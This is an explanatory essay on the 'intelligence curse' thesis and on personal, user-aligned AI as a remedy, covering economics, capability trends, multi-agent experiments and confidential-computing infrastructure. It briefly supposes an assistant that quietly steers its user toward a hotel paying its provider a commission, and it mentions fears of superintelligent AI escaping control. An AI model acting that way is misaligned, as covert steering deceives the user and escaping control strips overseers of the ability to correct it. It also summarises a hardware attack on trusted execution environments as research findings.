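# Spreading user-aligned personal AI as a remedy for the intelligence curse

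## What is the intelligence curse, and how is spreading AI meant to break it?

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence can do people's jobs, states and companies that draw their wealth from AI instead of human work will lose their reason to invest in people. Schools, wages and public services would then decay. The name alludes to the "resource curse", economists' term for the way many countries rich in oil or minerals do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies.

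Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two writers on AI, developed the idea of the intelligence curse over a few months. In a December 2024 essay, Laine argued that AI able to replace labour would make capital matter more and people less, and would entrench those already in power. Drago named the problem in his own essay, *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine (2025) then reworked the argument in a series of essays, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, published that April. The series added a three-part plan to *avert* (harden the world against AI catastrophes), *diffuse* (spread AI to ordinary people) and *democratize* (tie institutions more closely to citizens). Diffusion is the most unusual part. It ends with each person controlling an AI that works for them and earns them an income. Drago and Laine have since founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build such systems.

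### Why the powerful have needed everyone else

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and other large organisations with the resources to shape how everyone else lives. On their account, these organisations look after people for two reasons, neither of which requires kindness. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes its citizens' output collects more when they produce more, so it pays for schools, roads and honest courts. A technology company short of engineers offers them stock options and does their laundry.

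The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the economically useful work people do. Most earlier technology made workers more productive without replacing them. A company that bought its analysts laptops got more out of each analyst but still needed them, because nobody could give a laptop an assignment in plain English. AI that makes a person's work more valuable in this way is called augmentation, while AI that does the work without the person is called automation. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then to lay off staff layer by layer as the systems improve, until only the executives remain, and at some firms perhaps not even them. A firm that kept its staff out of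 loyalty would lose to competitors that automated.

As work shifts from people to AI, Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies, and on the companies that use AI, to take over from income tax. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine treat it as a warning sign that the curse is taking hold when a rich country's accounts start to look like those of Norway (about 30% of state revenue from oil), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining) or Saudi Arabia (75% from oil).

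Drago and Laine accept that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching, which is a common objection to their argument. But they deny that this preference would keep schools funded, because the state would no longer recover the cost from pupils' future taxes and parents without wages could not pay it themselves.

### The analogy with oil

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from resource rents and hardly any from taxing its people. Its rulers need wells, a pipeline, a port and the few workers who run them. An educated population adds little to the treasury. Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

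Neglect is not the only possible result. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide welfare to placate their people. Later uses of the analogy sometimes overlook this variation. *Position* (2026), which calls for an early tax on AI use, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

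Drago and Laine warn against relying on the Omani route. A regime that gives way to threats can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat. They also think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse it is modelled on. An oil state still employs human soldiers and clerks. Its rulers also know that oil will run out or lose its value, which gives them some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI would give them less reason to do so, because it keeps improving and doesn't run out.

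The most damaging doubt is that the fortunes of oil states may depend on what they were like before the oil. A commenter on *The intelligence curse: an essay series*, the LessWrong posting of the essays, complained that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be useful. Research on resource wealth gives the complaint some support. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) found that more resources lower a country's income where institutions favour grabbing and raise it where they favour production. If the same holds for AI, a well-governed country would simply get richer from it.

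Haber and Menaldo (2011) made a related point about democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Earlier studies had compared countries with one another, so they risked blaming oil for differences that already existed. Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006, controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, and found no evidence of a resource curse. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the time before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that this is because governments in developing countries only then captured rents that foreign companies had been taking.

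That timing supports Drago and Laine, whose mechanism depends on the money reaching the state, but only partly, because the finding is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, likewise reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Neither finding shows whether an established democracy would turn away from its citizens, and Drago and Laine cite a study in which states that were already fairly democratic when they found oil escaped the damage.

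Drago answered the commenter with older work on where states get their money. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes what kind of state it becomes. Miguel Centeno showed the same in nineteenth-century Latin America, where income from guano (bird droppings sold as fertiliser) let Peru's government drop other taxes and operate with hardly any contact with Peruvian society. This work supports the mechanism well. But the passage Drago quotes from Karl makes an exception for countries where "significant state building" came before the resource, and that surely includes the United States and most of Europe.

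For those countries, the argument depends on the claim that AI would reduce a state's need for its people more than oil did. Norway's governments still needed Norwegians to work, staff the ministries and serve in the army while the oil money came in, whereas a fully automated state would not. Drago and Laine may well be right about what would follow, but no country has ever been in that position, so the history of oil can't settle the question.

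Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related but broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well only because they could not run without human participation. As AI takes over their roles, people could lose influence over all three, even without a coup or an AI rebellion. In Drago and Laine's account, human elites stay in charge, at least for a while, and stop caring about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elites can lose control too, as they hand over more decisions to AI systems to keep up with rivals. Culture is also central to their argument, but *The Intelligence Curse* gives it little space.

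### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine borrow from two ways countries have escaped the resource curse. Norway put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and *democratize* follows that example. *Diffuse* follows other states that have tried to diversify their economies so that government revenue depends on people's work again.

Norway's example is hard to copy because the country had been a stable democracy with a competent, fairly honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) takes the fund as proof that a capable state can turn concentrated rents into public wealth, but points out that AI rents are likely to be internationally mobile. An AI company can choose where to book its licences and cloud contracts, whereas an oil field can't be moved. Living on redistribution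 also creates a political problem, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. Citizens who depend on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the government, which has gained leverage over them.

This is why Drago and Laine want to keep people economically relevant, meaning that they are needed to produce value and can therefore bargain. They think technology can do this because it has shifted power before. They take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were very effective and bronze was very scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could arm itself and dominate the battlefield. Once smiths could work iron, whole armies of ordinary men carried good weapons, massed infantry displaced the elite, and economic inequality fell.

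Drago and Laine favor differential technological development, which means choosing which technologies to build first so that protective or empowering ones arrive before dangerous ones. Its advocates, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argue that society has options besides speeding technology up or slowing it down. Drago and Laine want to develop AI that complements people before AI that replaces them. An obvious objection is that replacing people is more profitable. They answer that many of the most profitable AI products of early 2025 still kept a person in charge, and that even a few extra years would give political reform time to catch up.

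The three parts are easiest to understand in reverse order, which is how the authors derive them. They want institutions that answer to citizens. But institutions alone would not be enough, because the curse could take hold before the reforms were finished, and a state that gains nothing from its people would always be tempted to undo them. So people must keep some economic weight, which requires diffusion. Diffusion also puts powerful AI within reach of terrorists and criminals, and fear of a disaster gives governments a reason to restrict the technology. So the world first needs defences, including screening of DNA orders, better computer security and research on keeping AI systems under control. If these work, they remove the best argument for centralising AI.

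Drago and Laine most want to defeat that argument. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a global authority with the power to decide when anyone may train or release large models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for a high-security national project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an extreme case in which everyone wears a monitored tag, so that nobody can use a dangerous technology unseen. Any such body would control AI, and once AI does the work, whoever controls it also controls production. People outside would have nothing to withhold as leverage. They could only trust the authority to hand its power back, and Drago and Laine cite the Soviet "dictatorship of the proletariat", in theory temporary, as a reason not to trust it. Their reasoning is strong about what happens after a successful lockdown, but weaker as an answer to someone who thinks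 the defences will come too late. The LessWrong commenter thought so, expecting superintelligent AI to escape control and kill everyone before unemployment became the main problem. The reply was that people should work on both dangers, since nobody knows which will arrive.

Diffusion has two stages. The near-term aim is augmentation, which means building tools that keep a person in the loop, so that wages, skills and ownership spread widely while human work still has economic value. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, would help by limiting the prices AI companies can charge and by giving people a system no company can withdraw. Easy fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset such as one person's documents, would let individuals and small firms add their own knowledge to a model.

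Later, when few people can compete with AI at any task, the human role shifts to owning, delegating and deciding what is worth doing. User alignment is meant to support that role by making an AI follow one person's goals, judgement and taste closely enough to act for them across most of economic life. Most alignment work instead aims an AI at a general idea of human values or, more often in practice, at a company's policy, and leaves the user to give instructions within those limits. In this scheme, a personal AI is a system adapted to one person, under that person's control and acting on their behalf. Its earnings would belong to the person, and the state would tax the person's income instead of the AI's activity. This would restore the state's dependence on its citizens for revenue, which oil money removes.

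The same models would be useful for the *democratize* step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests faithfully and fast enough to keep up with automated institutions. Drago and Laine call them digital advocates and want policymakers to consult them about what a population thinks and values, in far more detail than a poll can give. An AI that already knows its user's judgement well enough to do business for them could presumably speak for them on a planning law. Kulveit and colleagues caution that giving people more direct influence over the state does not guarantee that it will serve them well, because AI may gradually change people's opinions.

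Drago and Laine admit that augmentation won't last for ever, and they ask more of institutions as human work loses value. Their proposals include campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies that pays citizens directly. This reliance on institutions is hard to reconcile with their claim that institutions cannot hold out for long against the incentives of powerful actors. Their answer is the personal AI of the later stage, which would have to keep its owner a source of tax revenue even after the owner's labour has lost its market value.

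## Would an AI aligned to one person keep that person economically relevant?

Personal AI in the later stage depends on what people gain in the earlier stage of augmentation. Drago and Laine hope people will leave that earlier stage with savings, stakes in businesses and data that nobody else has, which would make it harder for a few AI companies to take over the whole automated economy.

Data may keep its value longer than skill. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do any analysis cheaply, the scarce resource will be the right and the means to supply it with information. A small factory with ten years of notes on why its machines break down would still have something to sell. Drago and Laine want people to keep such records away from the big AI companies and to trade them only on terms that don't permanently give away their advantage.

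### Tools that need a person

Drago and Laine's main example of a tool that keeps a person in the loop is Cursor, which helps programmers write code. They want developers to build more AI that does only part of a job, such as planning or finding information. They compare the person directing it to a chief executive, who remains useful even if someone else in the company is better at every task.

Drago and Laine concede that the gains would be uneven. AI tools may help most at the frontier of a field, where AI alone is still patchy, so the best people could pull even further ahead. They think states and companies would still invest in people to find these rare talents. That is a weak guarantee for everyone else, because an institution can search for rare talent and still drop most candidates, as football clubs do with the children in their academies.

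AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that such tools help at all. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt points out that companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, so a little extra effort would not change much. That effort might not even lengthen the period in which people matter, because it would also speed up AI development.

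Laine replied in the comments that the direction of technology depends more on individuals and fashions than people assume. Laine considered the race to build human-like agents about half cultural and thought computer interfaces would be much worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter thought more than 99% of AI's value would come from automation, because real work is full of rare cases. The commenter also thought designs that keep a person involved would give up too much of that value to compete.

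Market trends in coding, at least, support the commenter's view. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Claude Code, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, will write over 20% of public commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub by the end of 2026.

### How long the first stage might last

Drago and Laine based their timeline on work by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability. In April 2025 Drago and Laine estimated that, on current trends, AI would take almost seven years (until roughly early 2032) to reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability and almost nine (until roughly early 2034) to reach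 one-year tasks.

The gap between the two dates implies that time horizons double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate at the time. Growing from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon is a twelvefold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, which would take about two years at that rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

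The slowdown hasn't come yet. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, still doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week.

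OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A month of work is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long, so reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a rough estimate is that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month around March 2028, almost four years sooner than Drago and Laine expected.

The week-long tasks imply a similar date. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability, more than five times its 80% horizon. If the week-long horizon is also at 50% reliability and the ratio has held, the best 80% horizon is now about seven hours, and one-month tasks are about 16 months away.

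Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people would not change the date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by about four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that noise in the task lengths probably makes the 80% horizons too short, which would make the date earlier.

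Drago and Laine warned that breakthroughs could speed things up. They also expected AI to take longer to handle vague work that depends on context, and that prediction has held up better. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since people in real jobs rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

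Results on freelance work are less reassuring. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. But freelancers usually start a project without years of experience with the client, so a high score doesn't show how well AI would do work that depends on such experience. For well-specified software work, though, if March 2028 is about right, more than half of the "at least a few years" that Drago and Laine counted on has passed.

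### What a personal agent could charge for

In the second stage, people can sell only work that depends on experience. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and unwritten. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers pay late and what will sell when it rains. Drago and Laine think the same limit applies to AI, and that the shopkeeper's own agent would do better work than a generic one because it would use that knowledge.

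Hayek's argument is a good reason to make decisions close to where the knowledge is, but it doesn't show that a person has to hold that knowledge. A retail chain could put its own AI in every shop, with access to the cameras and sales records. Greenblatt doubts that local data matters much. One commenter on Greenblatt's post added that most people have little personal data that would improve their AI's work, and that any model could use the data they do have if they put it in the prompt. Laine expects that aligning a model to one person will take further training as well as prompting.

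Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client can hire a generic agent whose output is worth $100 or an agent tuned to an experienced designer whose output is worth $130, and both cost the same to run. The designer can charge at most $30 for taste and experience, because above that the client would do better with the generic agent. If the generic agent improves until its output is worth $125, the limit falls to $5, even though the designer's agent is as good as before. If the designer's agent costs more to run, the difference comes out of what the designer can charge.

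If the designer's agent had also improved, to $155, the designer could still charge $30. Personal AI therefore keeps people economically relevant only if their judgement continues to add value as the underlying models improve. That seems plausible when a client wants this particular designer's style, but less so when they just want a good logo.

The designer has no claim on the rest of the value. If many companies offer generic agents, competition pushes the price down towards the running cost, and clients keep most of the benefit. If only a few do, those companies keep more of it. The designer can get a share only by owning something, such as stock in an AI company or a right created by law. For example, a government could require every working agent to operate under a citizen's licence and let each licence cover only a few agents. The designer could then rent out the licence like a taxi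 permit, and the income wouldn't depend on how good the designer's taste was.

Both kinds of income would pay the rent, but they affect the intelligence curse differently. If the designer's skill produces the $30, the state collects more tax by educating designers. Licence income would continue whether or not the designer had gone to school, and a legislature could give the licence to someone else. Taxing the person instead of the agent doesn't remove this weakness, because the state could collect the same money from whoever runs the agent.

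Drago and Laine also want a law that bars AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as top executives. They want it in place before companies are tempted to give AI such roles. The ban would reserve ownership and top jobs for people, but it wouldn't determine which people get them. A company with three shareholders could obey it and still run a million generic agents. Spreading the income would require another rule about who owns the agents, or a public fund like the one in *democratize*.

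Even the $30 may not last, because experts who record their knowledge train their replacements, which some call the "Codifier's Curse". A personal AI needs a detailed record of how its user thinks. An AI with a copy of that record can do the work without the user, and a company that obtains it can add the user's skill to its generic agent. Drago and Laine's advice to guard personal data would slow this down, but the user would then be living off the record, which is an asset like the licence. The user keeps contributing only by supplying new knowledge, as a fashion buyer does by visiting the shops each season.

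Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that people may hand power even to AIs that are loyal to them. An owner who checks every decision slows the AI down and may lose business to an owner who doesn't. But owners have a selfish reason to keep the final say over their money, and a loyal AI should warn them if they are about to lose it. These safeguards protect the owner's property without making the owner's judgement more useful.

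### Bargaining against stronger AI

Greenblatt is much more hopeful about AI as a representative. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem would go away if everyone had a capable AI loyal to them before they lost their power. The AI could invest its user's savings as well as anyone else's AI could. It could also warn the user when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. Drago asked how this differed from alignment to the user, and Greenblatt answered that it didn't. The technology may well be the same, but Greenblatt's representative mainly protects wealth and votes that people already have, while Drago and Laine's agent also has to earn an income.

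One commenter asked what an AI representative could do for a manual worker whom robots had outclassed and who had nothing to bargain with. The commenter also argued that corporations and governments will get more out of AI than ordinary people do as long as it works better in skilled hands, and that ordinary people will already have lost their power by the time the user's skill no longer matters. The commenter added that a government could require everyone's representative to put obeying the law first, and then change the law.

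Another commenter replied that those in power are rival groups, and that some of them would defend the system against the others. That is a fair answer to the fear of a government takeover, but it doesn't give workers any bargaining power. Laine's comment comes closer to an answer because it returns to the first stage. Laine argued that the more people can achieve with AI in the last years of human labour, the stronger their position will be when those years end. An AI representative would then be useful to someone with savings or a business. Someone with neither would still have a vote, but its value would depend on the institutions that count it.

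Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that even people with savings would face opponents with better AI. Someone who sues a large corporation today faces better lawyers, but the lawyers on both sides have human brains, and the weaker side sometimes outsmarts the stronger. If each side's thinking depends on how much computing power it can buy, Kulveit expects the cheap personal model to lose. Corporations would also gain more than individuals from the change, because they now have to spread their thinking across many employees, who lose information and disagree.

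A stronger AI's advantage depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a smarter system achieves. Drago and Laine think these returns are high in winner-take-all races, such as making a scientific discovery first or trading on financial markets, and low when success depends on having a particular piece of information or when a system is too chaotic to predict. They know of no general argument that either case is the normal one. Personal AI would do best where information counts most, which again makes local knowledge decisive. Kulveit also admits that nobody has a good theory of how AIs of unequal ability bargain. Kulveit's group began experiments on this but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

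Personal AIs are also harder to coordinate. Kulveit argues that a corporation can design its AIs to share information and act together, while personal AIs serve people who want different things. Paliskara and colleagues tested a version of this problem with five leading models. In 77 scenarios where several users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, they compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

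The separate agents did worse overall in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything also fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

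In another setting, users placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one of them made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered without having read it.

These results support Kulveit's worry, although the comparison favours the single agent. It received every user's request directly, whereas Hayek argued that a central planner can't collect what everyone knows. The experiments also measured how well the group did, and someone with a separate agent may care more about their own share. Many of the failures were easy to fix. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.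 The Opus 5 team's success rate then rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

The most effective remedy for the shared budget was an extra agent that led the others. For the group orders, it was a platform rule that made agents read their messages before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces won't always have a leader. In an economy of personal AIs, somebody would have to appoint that leader and write those rules. If a large AI company did it, people would depend on the kind of organisation that personal AI should free them from. Kulveit would rather give the task to a state committed to empowering its citizens, but the intelligence curse would weaken that commitment.

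## Can a personal AI be built and kept under its user's control?

Personal AI can free people from the large AI companies only if those companies don't control it. Most users will depend on others to store their emails and documents, train a model on them, store that model, and supply the computers it runs on. Any of these suppliers could copy the data, switch the model off or make it favour somebody else.

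In *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Drago asks for a model that "works for you, not for someone else". An AI can be safe for humanity and still fail this test. It might always refuse to help with a bioweapon, yet book its user into a hotel that pays the provider a commission. The interviewer, Gus Docker, gives the hotel example and fears that people will accept such assistants because they are free, as they accepted social media.

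Drago agreed that this was the likely default, but offered Apple as a better model, since it earns its money by selling people devices they want to work well. Apple has also sold influence over its users' choices, however. Evidence in the US antitrust case against Google showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Charging users directly reduces a provider's conflict of interest, but the provider can still take money from companies that want to influence those users.

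### Fitting a shared model to one person

Workshop Labs, Drago and Laine's company, set out to build an AI that passes the test. Drago and Laine (2025) announced the plan that April in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*. They complained that language models tend towards a bland average of what is online, and wanted to train models on individual people's knowledge instead. Workshop Labs later described a product that learns its user's voice, style and subjects, and keeps taking in new emails, documents and calendar events.

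Training a whole large model for each customer would cost far too much. The usual alternative is a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to a fixed model, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, called matrices, and works by multiplying its input *x* by one matrix *W* after another. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in *W*. Hu and colleagues kept *W* fixed and trained only two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to *W*, so that the model computes *Wx + BAx*.

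If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

Thousands of people can therefore share one copy of the base model, each with a small adapter file of their own. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. A user who wants to move to a better model has to train again from the original data, so keeping the data matters more than keeping the adapter. If the base model is closed, its owner can also make every adapter useless by withdrawing the model.

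### Silo and the trust that remains

The shared model runs in somebody else's data centre, where the operator could normally read whatever it processes. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor usually has to decrypt data before working on it. A trusted execution environment is hardware that hides the data from the machine's operator even while the processor is using it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the general approach confidential computing.

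Workshop Labs built a system called Silo on this kind of hardware, using an approach Drago outlined to The Cognitive Revolution before the launch. A user's emails and documents are encrypted on their way to the data centre, and only the protected environment, on Nvidia chips, can decrypt them. The hardware also provides an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which lets the user check that the program doesn't send the data anywhere else. After training, the system can encrypt the user's model before storing it, so that the company can't open it.

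This protection is cheap. Workshop Labs reported an overhead of less than 10%, with a two-hour run taking 11 minutes longer.

Drago wanted customers to have a guarantee that didn't depend on trusting Workshop Labs. Silo came close, but users still had to trust the chip makers, whose keys sign the attestations. They also had to trust the build process, because an attestation identifies the finished program but doesn't prove it was built from the published code. An audit was still pending when Workshop Labs reported its figures.

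Physical attacks are a harder problem. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected processors from Intel and AMD. They extracted the keys behind the attestations with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, and showed that an attacker could use those keys to get around Nvidia's protection too. The attack requires access to the server, which most thieves lack but the data centre's operator has, and the operator is one of the people the user wants protection from.

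Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers design principles and security risks for this approach. If large providers adopted this approach, their customers could get much of Silo's privacy without switching providers.

Customers would still not have much control. An operator who can't read a customer's model can still raise the price or shut the model down. To leave, the customer needs a copy of the adapter, a base model that anyone may run, and another host with suitable hardware. Encryption also doesn't determine what a court can demand from the customer. Drago supports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an "AI privilege" that would protect what people tell an AI, much as the law protects what they tell a lawyer.

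### Open weights still need expensive machines

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight base model, but Workshop Labs found that having the weights did not make training easy. It worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, a 594 GB model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training required eight data-centre GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI, and Workshop Labs had to patch the open-source tools. Even then, training cost 6 to 9 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as on a commercial training service.

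The tools have improved since then. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* announced open-source software for training adapters on K3, Moonshot's next big model, the day the model came out. In a 12-hour run, an adapter raised K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%.

That run used 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so hardware has become a bigger obstacle even though software has become less of one. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and the model needs more memory to run. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025 had 32 GB of memory, so a user would need 44 of them just to hold the parameters.

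Smaller models are more realistic for home use. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 276 billion parameters that performs about as well as a model 3.5 times its size. At four bits per parameter, it would need about 138 GB of memory, which an expensive workstation can provide, and an adapter would add little to that.

Demand from data centres is making such machines more expensive. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and PC shipments to fall by about 14%. Most people will therefore probably get private AI by renting protected hardware.

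Users can now choose an open model without falling far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, an open model with a three-month lag can handle tasks a little over half as long as the model it trails can. A designer with a personal agent would have to make up that difference before earning anything from their personal taste. The lag is probably longer for models small enough to run at home.

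### How much of a person can a model learn?

Training a personal AI would be wasted effort if a good prompt worked as well. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a mission essay that cites *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that prompts change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. Thinking Machines sells a training service, so it has an interest in this claim, but good independent evidence supports it for writing style.

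For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A panel of 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which were by AI. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from prompts alone. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI, with an odds ratio of about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.9 for quality. The median cost was $81 per author.

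Few people have written enough books to train a model on, and style is the easiest part of a person to learn from their writing. Judgement seems much harder to copy. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built AI "twins" of people from their detailed answers to earlier surveys, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes.

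The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The detailed data helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to predict any one person's exact answer. An agent making decisions for its user would need to predict those exact answers. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. If that holds for personal AI, it will work least well for people who have the least bargaining power from other sources. However, Peng and colleagues mainly gave the models this information in prompts, and training the models on it might work better.

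Training that personalises a model can also weaken its other abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics. Models trained with adapters generally learned less than fully fine-tuned ones, but kept more of their other abilities. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a personal AI, which needs to stay competent in subjects its user doesn't know.

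*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Yijiang River Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of learning individual users' preferences on three datasets. The methods' results differed by up to 36% when users disagreed strongly. More worryingly, personalisation made safety up to 20% worse.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user doesn't want anything harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary collection of instructions, and its rate of harmful answers on their test rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A system like Silo would make such damage harder to prevent, because the provider couldn't see the training data to screen it. The provider could perhaps run safety tests on the finished model inside the protected environment and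 see only the scores.

Personalisation is also hard to test. In a demonstration for *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines asked its model to train itself to write without the letter "e". The model generated the training data, ran the job and loaded its new weights. Ordinary users may soon be able to order a fine-tuned model just as easily. A computer can check a text for the letter "e", but only the user can tell whether an agent made the decision they would have made, and they have to review its work to do so.

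### From Workshop Labs to Thinking Machines

Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines in April 2026, a year after Drago and Laine announced their plan. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Drago as a member of its technical staff.

The move fits the founders' aims. Like Drago and Laine, Thinking Machines uses Hayek's argument about local knowledge to call for many different AIs, and it wants users' values in the model's weights. It also had much of what Workshop Labs had struggled to build from open-source tools. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune large models without managing the hardware, and it had the money to train models from scratch.

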